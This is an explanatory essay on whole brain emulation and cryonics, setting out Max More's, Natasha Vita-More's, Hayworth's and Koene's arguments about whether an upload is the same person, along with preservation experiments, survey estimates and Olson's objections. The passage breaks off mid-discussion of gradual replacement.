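# Whole-brain-emulation and cryonics advocates on upload continuity and rights

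## The advocates, their procedures and how far these have come

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for building a working model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's mental functions. Nobody has built one for a human or a mouse, but a small group of philosophers, neuroscientists and cryonics organisers argue that a person could survive death in this form. If a laboratory scanned a dead woman's preserved brain and built an emulation from the data, the emulation might wake, remember her wedding, and claim her name, house and marriage. If the emulation is her, her heirs may have to return the house. Otherwise she is dead, and someone has to explain to the emulation that it is a new person, even though it sincerely remembers being her.

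Most of the people with a personal stake in the answer are cryonicists. Cryonics means preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Biostasis is the broader term for any method, cold or chemical, that stops a body or brain from decaying. The movement is small. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (Radomski and Vita-More, 2026) reports 2,859 members across three organisations in September 2024, about half of them at the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona. Some members set up revival trusts, which hold a preserved person's assets until that person is revived.

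### The advocates

Max More, a philosopher, was Alcor's president and chief executive from 2010 to 2020; James Arrowood now holds the post. In his 1995 doctoral dissertation, More asked what about a person continues through great change, and his account of death grew out of the same question. His wife, Natasha Vita-More, a designer and futurist, has worked on imagined future bodies and on laboratory tests of cryopreservation, and was still publishing on biostasis in October 2026. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, gave the field the term "substrate-independent mind" and co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research towards emulation. Kenneth Hayworth, also a neuroscientist, was president of the Brain Preservation Foundation when it awarded its two prizes. He has defended uploading since 2010 in an essay whose subtitle, as given on the foundation's reading list, describes brain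 preservation followed by mind uploading as "a cure for death".

Much of the rest of the discussion has appeared in Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, whose writers have differing aims. Aschwin de Wolf argued against Hayworth's programme in *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation* (2013). He described Alcor's aim as reversible suspended animation, which means keeping the brain viable by today's medical criteria for as long as possible and leaving as little as possible for later medicine to repair. Chemical fixation cross-links proteins, which kills the tissue. De Wolf also objected that promoters of chemical preservation had tied it to a single method of revival, uploading, so that a potential supporter had to accept substrate-independent minds as well as an already strange procedure. Cell repair, however advanced, required no such "shift in thinking about human biology and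 identity".

He thought the feasibility of uploading was an empirical question that thought experiments could not settle, and he did not call it impossible. He also pointed out that a cryopreserved brain could be scanned too. The camps also overlap, since de Wolf thanked More, then Alcor's president, for encouragement and contributions to the article. The Brain Preservation Foundation was open about its own preference. The archived page of its *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8* links to an overview of its prize-winning method under the title "Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation is Cryonics for Uploaders".

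### The procedures

Popular writing uses "uploading" for several different things, which Koene's circle tries to keep apart. Carboncopies' undated *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* describes the goal as a substrate-independent mind, one whose functions can run on hardware other than the biological brain, much as portable code runs on many makes of computer. Whole brain emulation is the approach to that goal that stays closest to present neuroscience. Mind uploading is the transfer of a person's mind from the brain to other hardware, and the result is an upload. Carboncopies assumes throughout that the mind is computable, and it challenges doubters to produce one mental phenomenon that demonstrably defeats computation. That challenge seems fair for behaviour, but it is harder to say what such a demonstration would look like for conscious experience, so the lack of one is weaker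 evidence that experience is computable.

Scan-and-copy is the form of uploading that could be used on a dead patient. Technicians preserve the brain, scan it (usually destroying it) and build an emulation from the data. Gradual replacement would begin with a living brain and swap its neurons for artificial equivalents a few at a time, perhaps while the person stayed awake. Many people find gradual replacement much less alarming, a preference that Koene and the writer Keith Wiley called a fallacy in 2015. It is not an option for anyone already in storage unless somebody first restores the brain to life.

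Ralph Merkle's *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018) starts with restoration and describes three ways of reviving patients from storage. The first is repair in place. Robots about two microns across would tunnel through the frozen circulatory system at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, coming within roughly 20 microns of every point in the brain. They would assess the tissue region by region, leave regions in good condition to be warmed and repaired as liquid, and rebuild those in poor condition while still cold. Merkle expects that cryonicists will have to develop these robots themselves, because ordinary medicine has little use for machines that work at such temperatures.

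Merkle's second route, scan-and-restore, suits badly damaged patients. A molecular scan would record the position and type of every atom. Software would then correct the damage in the digital record, with no time pressure because the record does not decay. A machine that Merkle likens to a 3D printer for atoms would rebuild the body from the corrected record. The scanning methods he can describe in detail all take the tissue apart, layer by layer. At the rates he assumes, scanning a brain 100 millimetres thick would take about 100 days. The third route, scan-to-emulation, uses the same kind of scan but runs the corrected brain as an emulation instead of rebuilding the body, so it might be available first.

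None of this equipment exists, and Merkle's figures are estimates of what physics allows. His article is more useful on what patients would accept. Some would take whichever method would revive them soonest, while others might refuse a destructive scan even if that meant never being revived. He recommends that Alcor ask its members about this on a form before they are preserved.

A person who refuses a destructive scan is rejecting not only uploading by that method but also scan-and-restore, a form of biological revival. The restored patient has a living human body, but it shares no more of the original tissue than a computer would (unless the machine reuses the old atoms). Merkle himself compares the procedure to waking from a backup after a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks an upload is merely a copy has the same reason to think so of the restored patient.

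Philosophers distinguish numerical identity from psychological continuity. A woman of seventy is numerically identical to the girl she was at seven, meaning that they are the same individual, though they are no longer much alike. Her granddaughter may resemble that girl far more closely but is a different individual. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, character and values. The woman may no longer remember being seven, but at twenty she did, at forty-five she remembered being twenty, and so on up to the present. In ordinary life the two relations occur together, so nobody needs to choose between them. Emulation could separate them, because a computer can run the same emulation twice, and two uploads might each be psychologically continuous with the woman without being the same individual. The advocates disagree about what follows from that. Laboratory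 work bears on an earlier step in the argument, whether preservation keeps whatever carries memory and character.

### Preserved structure

Some of the evidence that a stopped brain might keep its contents comes from surgery. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity ceases, and the patient later wakes with long-term memory and personality largely unharmed. *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review of the field, takes this as evidence that long-term memories are stored in lasting physical structure and do not need continuous activity. Short-term memory probably does need it, so an upload might well not remember the person's last hours.

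In 2010, the Brain Preservation Foundation set out to learn whether anyone could preserve that structure across a whole brain. According to Popular Science's *Researchers Have Preserved An Entire Rabbit Brain*, competitors for the small mammal prize had to preserve a brain at least the size of a mouse's for extreme long-term storage, with all its neurons and synapses intact and visible under an electron microscope. The company 21st Century Medicine won with a rabbit brain, in work led by Aurelia Song (then known as Robert McIntyre). It received $26,735, according to Healthcare Innovation's *New brain preservation technique could be a path to mind uploading* (2018). The team won the large mammal prize on 13 March 2018. The foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* reported that the team had preserved synaptic connectivity across an entire pig brain in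 a way compatible with centuries of storage.

The team preserved both brains using aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. They pumped a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place, added antifreeze compounds, and cooled the brain until it set like glass. Hayworth said of the rabbit brain, "Every neuron and synapse looks beautifully preserved across the entire brain", in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*.

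De Wolf complained in 2013, before the method existed, that the contest's judges would rely on microscopy alone. Fixed tissue cannot be revived and tested, and the judges compare it with images that also come from fixed tissue, so they would miss any flaw common to all fixation. The objection about shared flaws is somewhat weaker now, because comparisons with brain tissue frozen without chemicals mostly show a similar fine structure, but the lack of a functional test remains a problem. The prizes show that a skilled team can preserve the visible wiring of a large mammal's brain under laboratory conditions. They don't show whether the wiring holds the pig's memories, and a human patient whose heart stopped some hours before the team arrived is in a much worse position than the pig.

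Alcor's preferred method, vitrification without fixation, has advanced more slowly. Radomski and Vita-More cite a preprint by researchers at 21st Century Medicine and Alcor who vitrified animal and human brains and found that the fine structure was preserved, though the brains shrank and incomplete removal of the antifreeze damaged some tissue. Surgeons have transplanted a vitrified and rewarmed kidney into a rat and it kept the rat alive, but no one has done anything comparable with a mammal's brain.

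### A memory test, in worms

One experiment did test memory after revival. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) exposed newly hatched larvae of a nematode about a millimetre long to benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, at the age when the worms form a lasting response to odours. They vitrified the animals at the next larval stage, revived them, let them grow up and measured how the adults moved in relation to the smell. The learned response survived both vitrification and slow freezing.

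Vita-More called the work a breakthrough that autumn in *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals* (2015), published in Alcor's magazine. Eleven years later, she and Radomski were much more guarded, noting that no independent group had replicated the result and that a worm has about 300 neurons, against roughly 86 billion in a human brain. A more important limit for uploading is that the same worms came back, in the same bodies with the same cells. Nobody read the memory out of a worm or ran it on a computer. The experiment therefore supports cryonicists who hope for biological revival, but it helps uploaders only indirectly, as a sign that cold storage need not destroy a simple memory.

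### What neuroscientists expect

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024 on whether a memory could be read out of a preserved brain. They wrote to researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and to contributors to a large computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 33 from the memory researchers and 279 from the conference contributors.

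Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths. Agreement was weaker on more practical questions. Only 45.6% agreed that one could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one complete down to the biomolecules. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that a brain successfully preserved by the prize-winning method would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, with one cluster of answers near 75% and another near 10%.

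The survey also covered emulation, defined as a digital brain that responds indistinguishably from the original. Respondents' median estimate was a 40% probability that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour from its preserved brain and general knowledge of how the species' neurons fire. The median rose to 62% if recordings had also been made from that brain while the animal was alive. The 40% estimate is the relevant one for cryonics patients, because nobody recorded their neurons before they died.

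These are the opinions of a self-selected minority. The response rates were 12.1% and 7.3%, and one of the three authors works for a biostasis foundation, although the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The questions also assumed ideal preservation. Physicians are more doubtful. McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 of them in the United States for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough neural information for revival. Neither figure would satisfy a regulator, but both are well above the zero that critics of cryonics tend to assume. The neuroscientists' median dates for an even chance of an emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They gave those dates in 2024, before AI's more recent advances in research,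 so the dates may be too late.

### Emulation so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest technical account of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may write just as she did, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent something plausible. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, a chatbot built from someone's messages is not an upload of that person.

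The same authors count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest dense reconstruction of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons. The largest for a human brain covers about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its cells. Costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of fish.

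A bigger problem than money may be that a wiring map does not by itself determine how each neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. They plan to learn the rules in small animals, where researchers can both record a brain's activity and map its wiring, and then apply them to larger animals. Scan-and-copy for the dead depends on that plan working, since only structure can be observed in a dead brain. The researchers leave consciousness and the preservation of personality outside their scope.

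The most striking result since then came in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems ran a model of a real fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and some fifty million synapses, inside a simulated body that walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a technology blog's account, stresses that the model has no rules for changing its own connections, so it cannot form a memory. The demonstration suggests that wiring alone can produce a good deal of behaviour. But all flies groom, whereas an upload's claim to be a particular woman rests on what she alone learned, and no emulation has yet reproduced an individual animal's learned past. A human upload with the fly's limitation might remember her wedding but form no new memories after she was revived.

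Merkle saw that even a much better result would leave the question "Did we do it right?" Asking revived patients how they feel is not enough, because many people who have never been frozen say that they do not feel like themselves. For experimental animals, he proposes tiny devices that would record every nerve impulse before preservation and again after revival. Researchers would build an emulation from each set of recordings and look for differences beyond those that normal learning would produce. This is a sensible test of how well the procedure was done, if anyone can ever build the devices. It would not establish who has woken up, because two copies of the same woman, made from one good scan, would both pass.

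## Max More and Natasha Vita-More on surviving a change of body, from 1991

In *The Third State*, published in *Cryonics* in January 1991, Max More complained that too many cryonicists used the word "death" inaccurately. He proposed a category between life and death for people whose bodies have stopped working but whose personalities a future technology might still recover. It included frozen patients and people with no body left. More argued that if somebody thoroughly analysed a dying woman's brain and stored the result reliably, she would not be dead, because the information for restoring her would still exist. She would live again once that information was running in a new brain or a suitable computer.

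A sceptic will answer that someone very like her would live again, and that she would not. More's reply takes up much of his 1995 dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*. ("Diachronic" means existing through time.)

### The right kind of cause

The dissertation builds on the work of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, a reductionist about persons. Parfit thought that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events, with no soul or other further fact. In *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (posted online in 2014), More assumes this position without defending it.

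Under Parfit's psychological criterion, a later person is the same individual as an earlier one if the later person is psychologically continuous with the earlier one, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person. For the chain of continuity to hold, a person must keep, over any day, at least half as many direct psychological connections as hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life.

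More asks what counts as the right kind of cause and ranks four answers from strictest to loosest. On the narrow view, only the normal cause counts, which is the continued existence of the brain. The wide view allows any reliable cause. The widest view allows any cause, and More divides it into two readings. On the conservative reading, which he holds, the earlier person must help cause the later one, but the causal route may be indirect and unreliable. On the extreme reading, exact likeness is enough, even if the earlier person did not help cause the later one.

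Five imaginary cases show where the theories differ. In the first, surgeons move a sick man's brain into a cloned body. In the second, a booth in Los Angeles scans a traveller and disperses his atoms, and a booth in Tokyo rebuilds him from new ones. In the third, set in 2330, a group called the Order of Universal Immortalism works out Francis Bacon's personality from the traces he left and gives it a living body. The fourth comes from Frank Tipler's idea of an "Omega Point", at which our remote descendants resurrect the dead by creating every possible person, including one exactly like Bacon. In the fifth, a man exactly like Bacon appears out of nothing in front of Los Angeles City Hall.

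| Does the original person survive? | Narrow | Wide | Widest, conservative (More's view) | Widest, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain transplant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transporter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heroic reconstruction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omega Point resurrection | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance duplicate | No | No | No | Only on its radical version |

(The moderate version of the extreme reading still demands that something cause the later person, even something unconnected with the earlier one.)

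Scan-and-copy most resembles the transporter, but the heroic reconstruction also matters to cryonicists. A stored patient will wake only if strangers, perhaps a century from now, decide to revive her, and More considers a process less reliable when it depends on other people's decisions. A theory that required reliable causes might therefore not count her as having survived, even if the revival worked perfectly.

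### Why he accepts three cases and rejects two

In discussing the transporter, More relies mainly on Parfit's story of a neurosurgeon. In one operation she replaces a patient's brain with exact replicas of its parts, a hundredth at a time, joining each new piece to the rest before she removes the next. In another she removes the whole brain before inserting the same replicas. More adds that the patient is under anaesthetic both times. The patient ends up with the same new parts in the same arrangement, and only the order of removals and insertions differs. More cannot see how that order could be the difference between life and death. He also imagines a robot surgeon so fast that each new part touches the old brain for only nanoseconds, which makes the contact look even less important.

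More uses the same story to argue that survival doesn't require a reliable process. The surgeon might have had a heart attack while the skull was empty, or learned that her patient was wicked and left the job unfinished. If she finishes, the patient has survived, however lucky he was. More moves a bit quickly from this case to the heroic reconstruction. An operation that might have failed is still a fairly direct transfer of structure, whereas the Immortalists have to infer Bacon's from evidence scattered around the world. More thinks that directness reduces to reliability and to whether the cause operates inside or outside the brain, so he sees no separate obstacle. A reader who thinks the route itself matters will probably not accept the cases beyond the transporter.

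More has another argument for anyone convinced, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel was, that a person is essentially a brain. Nagel imagined a community whose members each year enter a machine that destroys them and builds replicas that have not aged. On Nagel's view, no person survives this, but a "series-person" does, meaning a sequence of embodied brains linked by psychological continuity. Following Parfit, More proposes that we could start using "I" to mean the series-person. He compares the change to giving up the idea of a "day-person", for whom sleep is fatal because it interrupts consciousness. We don't mourn day-persons every night, because an uninterrupted stream of consciousness isn't what matters to us, and he thinks keeping the same brain isn't either.

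Max More knew that these arguments leave many people uneasy. He suggests that everyone's intuitions come from a world in which brains have always carried minds, so they are poor guides to cases where the two are separated. He reports that his own reactions to the stranger cases changed as he got used to the theory. His report is candid, but it is weak evidence for the theory, since familiarity can make a false theory feel natural too.

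More still insists on some causal link. Daniel Kolak and Raymond Martin had argued that none is necessary. They imagined a universe in which a hidden process produces each moment of a person's life and no moment affects the next, and thought that people who discovered this would go on believing in persons. More replies that there would be no persons in such a universe. Intentions would not lead to actions, and evidence would not lead anyone to a conclusion, since the hidden process would have produced the same results anyway. He therefore requires that the earlier person help explain both why the later one exists and why the two are alike. The Immortalists built their Bacon because the original had lived, and they gave him the original's traits. Tipler's descendants would have produced their Bacon even if the original had never been born, and there is no explanation at all for the man at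 City Hall.

This argument is convincing for a life with no causal links, but less so for a life missing only one, because the Omega Point Bacon would reason and act normally from his first moment. That weakness hardly matters for uploading, since any emulation made from a scan owes its character to the scanned brain.

### Deanimate and inactivate

*Cryonics* published the dissertation's second chapter across two issues, in late 1994 and early 1995. In *The Terminus of the Self* (1994), More starts from an ambiguity in the word "dead". A driver may call a broken-down car dead even though it can be repaired. A car flattened by a crusher is dead in a stronger sense, because too little of its structure remains for anyone to repair it. More reserves the word "death" for this irreversible loss.

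Max More then distinguishes irreversible from permanent loss of consciousness. Doctors sometimes decide in advance not to resuscitate a patient whose heart stops, although they could, because the restored life would be brief and unpleasant. That patient has lost consciousness permanently but not irreversibly. More calls such a person "permanently dead", and reserves "theoretically dead" for someone whom no possible technology could bring back. Permanent death depends partly on what other people choose to do. Two men may be in the same physical condition a minute after their heart attacks, but if one will be successfully preserved and revived and the other cremated, only the second is permanently dead.

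More distinguishes three kinds of continuity to find out what has to be lost in theoretical death. Structural continuity holds while the arrangement of a body's or brain's parts persists, even if the atoms change. Functional continuity holds while the body keeps working or the mind keeps operating. Informational continuity requires only that enough information survive for somebody to rebuild the brain, or some other support for consciousness, and restore its function. He argues that only informational continuity is essential. A scanner that takes a brain apart layer by layer ends structural and functional continuity. But if technicians use the scan to build a new brain or program a computer, he holds that the same person continues, because the new system has its structure because of the old one.

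A stored patient isn't alive either, so More calls her "deanimate", his word for anyone who has lost the functions on which consciousness depends but might regain them. Without help, a deanimate person deteriorates until she is dead. If cold or chemicals stop the decay, she is "biostatic". If her brain is gone and only the data remain, she is "inactivate". In *The Third State*, More had used "inactivate" for the whole category, partly because the film *Re-Animator* had given "deanimation" unpleasant associations for some people, but by 1994 he had accepted "deanimate".

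Ralph Merkle proposed a very similar criterion in a 1992 article in *Medical Hypotheses*. Its current wording, in Merkle's *Information-Theoretic Death*, is that a person is dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that recovering them is no longer possible in principle. He compares the patient to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working at once, but its memory is still on the disk. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the memory, and cremation does the same to a person. More said that his reductionism was essentially the view that Merkle and another cryonicist, Mike Perry, called informational. But Merkle's criterion concerns only whether enough is left for a restoration, and More's argument about causes is needed to show that a restoration in a computer would be the same individual.

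Both definitions of death depend on what physics allows. In More's story, the Immortalists rebuild Bacon seven centuries after he died, so by More's own theory Bacon cannot have been theoretically dead. The story works only because future scientists overthrow quantum mechanics. Merkle likewise concedes that new physics, such as certain kinds of time travel, would change which losses are final. *Defining Death*, an undated page from an online guide to brain preservation, still proposes the information-theoretic definition but limits it to the information that the person values, so whether someone counts as dead also depends on the patient.

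Information may also survive only in part. More imagines a man called Jones whose head injury leaves him unable to recognise anyone or hold a conversation. In More's view, the original Jones has died and a new individual now has his body. A woman called Smith declines to the same condition over several years because of a brain tumour, but she has survived, because no single day's change broke her continuity. It's hard to believe that two equally damaged people could differ in this way. Jones's case is the relevant one for uploading, since a scan happens all at once. If an emulation woke with most of the patient's character missing, More's theory would make it a new person, even though its makers had copied it only from her brain.

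### What rights the deanimate should have

Max More thought the choice of words had practical effects. If we regard an inactivate person as dead, he wrote in *The Terminus of the Self*, we will "withdraw all their rights and disregard their interests" in living again. We will then make no effort to revive her and will treat the data as we treat ashes. He saw no obvious difference between this and disconnecting a comatose patient whom future treatment could wake. Treating her this way would also wreck her plans for her later life more completely than destroying all her assets could.

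He allowed an exception that considerably weakens the protection. If an inactivate person left no money for her revival and nobody else will ever pay for it, we would be correct to regard her as permanently dead. Other people's refusal to revive her then helps make it true that she is dead. Merkle made the related point that, in ordinary usage, "death" marks a change in the patient's standing within the group, not in the patient.

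More closes the essay by proposing that the law recognise deanimate persons, whom it now treats as dead, and give them more rights than the dead but fewer than the living. They would lose rights that depend on awareness, so nobody could bind them to a new contract. They would keep rights against harm, including a right not to be killed, and some control over their finances through agents they chose in advance or others appointed later. He also proposes that doctors be able to declare a patient deanimate before the whole brain has died, so that preservation could begin while the brain was in good condition.

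These proposals cover people waiting for revival. More's theory implies that the woman who wakes is the same woman who owned the house, but the essay does not say that her ownership of it or her marriage should resume.

### Designed bodies

Natasha Vita-More approached survival as a designer. She dates her whole-body prosthetic, Primo Posthuman, to 1996, and says in Coursalytics' profile *Natasha Vita-More* that she developed it into a "Nanobody" in 2022. The version in KurzweilAI's *Radical body design "Primo Posthuman"* (2002) imitates a sales brochure and lists More and Merkle among its collaborators. Buyers would get replaceable genes, a choice of gender, error-corrected memory and several viewpoints running in parallel. The brain would have 100 quadrillion synapses, compared with 100 trillion in the twentieth-century model. The warranty jokingly offers a replacement body on request,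 though owners who abused the old one must pay. The brochure gives no argument for its assumption that whoever wakes up in the replacement is still the owner.

In her doctoral thesis, *Life Expansion* (2012), Vita-More set out to prolong life while "sustaining personal identity". She defined life expansion as increasing the time a person is alive and diversifying the matter in which the person exists. A person might alternate between a physical body and a virtual one, and IEET's *Substrate Autonomous, Networked Avatar Bodies by Design* describes her plan for "mind-driven avatars" for people who enjoy both. She also wanted to protect minds against loss, and told PRI (2013) that it "seems rather ridiculous that we back up our computers" and leave our minds to chance. In an interview for Nikola Danaylov's *Transhumanist Natasha Vita-More on Whole Body Prosthetic* (2013), she discussed backing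 up the body too, and the problem of identity in moving between substrates.

In the interview, Vita-More suggested that one mind might occupy several bodies at once, with a central mind and sub-minds, according to *Mind Uploading and Identity* (2013), a response by the technology writer Steve Morris. Morris liked the idea, provided the mind spread gradually from a living brain into artificial hardware. He thought a destructive upload would break continuity, destroying the original and leaving only a copy.

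*The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (posted online in 2014), More's chapter on technological transformation, supplies some of the argument that the designs lack. In it, he asks when an added device becomes part of a person. A forklift truck does not become part of its user, even one who needs it to reach food, because the dependence is almost entirely one-way. A powered exoskeleton comes closer when surgeons connect it to the nervous system, and closer still if it grows stronger with exercise. More calls this relation functional integration, which involves mutual support, feedback, a tendency to return to balance, and adaptation. The device need not touch the body, so a remote body controlled by one mind could qualify, as long as nobody else's access interfered.

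He also argued that neither the matter nor the form of a body matters to identity in itself. If he woke up in a huge scaly body, he would still have his memories, intentions and values. He might lose some abilities, and his character might change as people ran away from him, but only those effects would matter to his identity. He held that some high-level functions do matter in themselves, including perceiving, communicating, moving and acting on things. An upload without senses or any means of action would thus have lost part of the person, and Vita-More's virtual bodies would provide these necessary functions. The argument assumes that consciousness doesn't require biological neurons. He strongly doubted that they were required, but accepted that if they were, some of their workings would matter to identity too.

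More gives values the most weight in his account of identity and memories of past events fairly little, so a memory test such as Vita-More's worm experiment is less central to his theory than it may seem. He also revises Parfit's rule that at least half of a person's psychological connections must hold from one day to the next. A person who lost 40% of her characteristics every day would pass Parfit's test but have about an eighth of them left after four days. More proposes instead that identity persists as long as change stays within the person's capacity to absorb it. New abilities don't threaten identity if the old character remains intact. But someone who received a thousand times as many synapses and several parallel viewpoints in one afternoon might not survive as a person.

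### Olson's objection

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson grants for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person, but he denies that you or I could become that person. We appear to be material things. A material thing can change all its matter over time, as animals do, but it can't survive losing all of it at once. Moving a stone or a dog requires moving some of its matter, so neither can be sent by telegraph. Uploading transfers information from the brain but none of its matter. If we are organisms or brains, uploading therefore leaves us behind, however good the scanner is.

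Olson quotes a line in which Daniel Dennett identifies a person with an organisation of information. More had quoted the same line with approval, after suggesting that we are "software and not hardware". Olson replies that such a pattern is like the text of *Moby-Dick*, which many volumes can share and which never changes, whereas people change, as when they fall asleep and wake up. Olson seems right, and More would do better to drop the slogan, which his theory doesn't need because his fourth chapter describes a person as an embodied psychology.

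More's best reply, in his first chapter, is to treat a person as a whole that extends through time and is made up of stages, as a railway line is made up of stretches of track. The early stages might be living tissue and the later ones computer hardware. Every stage would be material, and the only thing that would have to be transmitted is the information that makes each later stage depend on the earlier ones.

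Olson says an appeal to temporal parts may be the best defence of uploading, and he accepts that on this metaphysics a conscious material thing could pass from a body to a computer. He doubts that the thing would be a person. On the same metaphysics, there is also an object made up of you until midnight and your neighbour afterwards, which nobody thinks is a person. He suggests that stages belong to one person only if the earlier has a selfish reason to care about the later. He imagines kidnappers who scan his brain harmlessly, create a computer person from the data, and let him choose whether they torture that person or the human being who leaves the scanner. Even if he were completely selfish, he would far rather they tortured the computer person, but if uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent. He is not very confident about this.

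The dissertation contains two possible answers. One is that such preferences are habits from a world without uploads, which is somewhat persuasive. The other is in the fourth chapter, where More compares attachment to one's own body with preferring a Leonardo sketch to an atom-for-atom duplicate. He says the preference may not be irrational, but it cannot affect whether one survives. This second answer is a problem for him because his argument for series-persons rests on what people care about. He can't rely on their concerns when these favour psychological continuity and dismiss them when they favour the body.

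The kidnapping also differs from cryonics because the patient would have no living body left to prefer. Olson replies that what matters to her shouldn't depend on whether somebody else exists, which leads to the dispute over branching identity. Being made of matter is compatible with surviving as an upload only if people have temporal parts, which many philosophers deny. Even on that view, Olson points out, whether a computer running Wittgenstein's mind would be Wittgenstein or a replica depends on how we use the word "person". A judge deciding whether the emulation owned the house would therefore have no deeper fact to discover.

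## Koene, Hayworth and the dispute over copying a brain, from 2010

Kenneth Hayworth thinks people who reject uploading are like a patient who refuses a life-saving operation for a bad reason. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) describes a man with an aneurysm deep in his brain whose doctor offers him deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. The procedure would cool him until his brain activity stopped, giving surgeons an hour at 10°C to clip the aneurysm. The man has read that consciousness emerges from the brain's activity, so he assumes nobody could come back after that activity stopped completely, and he declines. The aneurysm bursts a week later. By the time his son has grown up, the operation has saved other patients, and the son concludes that bad philosophy killed his father.

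Surgeons have used this operation since the late 1950s, and Hayworth expects our grandchildren to say the same of us. In his scenario for 2110, a hospital uploads a woman by scanning and copying her brain at a resolution of five nanometres, and she goes home to her family in a robot body. Hayworth writes that he will fight for his right to such a procedure as he would for any surgery that could save his life. He is claiming a right to choose a treatment, and does not discuss what the upload would own or whether it would still be married.

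The surgery supports only part of this. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, lists four breaks in scan-and-copy: the new brain is in a different place, it consists of new matter, activity pauses, and the whole brain stops and has to restart from scratch. Cold surgery involves the pause and the restart, but the brain stays where it is and keeps its matter. The operation is therefore strong evidence against the view that a person ends whenever brain activity ends, but no evidence against the view that a person is a particular brain, because the patient has the same brain throughout.

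Some people reply that a trace of activity must continue even in a very cold brain. Wiley answers that doctors have revived drowning victims from about 13°C, although neurons stop firing at around 21°C. If the hidden stream of activity breaks at 12°C, and a hospital records that Alice fell below that temperature and Bob did not, everyone, including Alice, could believe for decades that she is a copy, until somebody finds that both readings were wrong. Nothing in either life would have shown the mistake. This argument works well against an undetectable stream, but less well against people who care about having the same brain, since a witness in the operating theatre could see whether anyone had swapped it.

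### Hayworth's two selves

The case for copying therefore depends on Hayworth's account of the self, which he divides in two. The "POVself", or point-of-view self, is whatever a person is experiencing at the moment. The "MEMself" is everything stored in the brain's wiring, including facts, past events, skills, habits of reaction and ways of perceiving. He argues that the POVself is tiny and mostly not unique, since Ken feeling happy is much more like John feeling happy than like Ken feeling sad.

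The POVself is also a poor judge of what a person has lost. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke that destroyed his ability to understand speech, and notice nothing until his wife spoke to him at home. Brain damage took Clive Wearing's memories of past events and left him unable to form new ones. He repeatedly wrote in his notebook that he had just become conscious for the first time, yet he seemed normal while playing the piano.

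Hayworth compares our sense of self to a visual illusion. Only the centre of our vision is sharp, but we seem to see everything in front of us sharply because we can look anywhere else within about 300 milliseconds. He suggests that our whole past seems present in the same way, because we can quickly recall any part of it. An upload with the same memories would have the same feeling, and he concludes that an uploaded copy of us "will be us".

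The examples show that memories, broadly understood, make Ken different from John, but not that anything with Ken's memories is Ken. A serial number distinguishes a banknote from every other, but a forger who prints another note with that number has still made a second note. Hayworth thinks the facts allow us to identify with the MEMself, in which case uploading cures death, or with the POVself, whose basic features everyone shares, in which case personal death becomes meaningless. He leaves out a third option, since someone can accept all his neuroscience and identify with her own living brain instead. He grants that science cannot tell anyone what to count as the true self, and he treats the weighting of his two options as personal preference, so it is hard to see what mistake a well-informed person makes if she refuses uploading because she values her brain.

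### The arguments from distance and speed

Many people who reject scan-and-copy would accept gradual replacement. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that this position is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, identical down to the last atom and made of billions of tiny devices that each do one neuron's job. They then link the two through an imaginary third procedure, instantaneous replacement. Devices spread through the living brain, one beside each neuron, and each learns how that neuron behaves. A master switch then makes all the devices take over at once.

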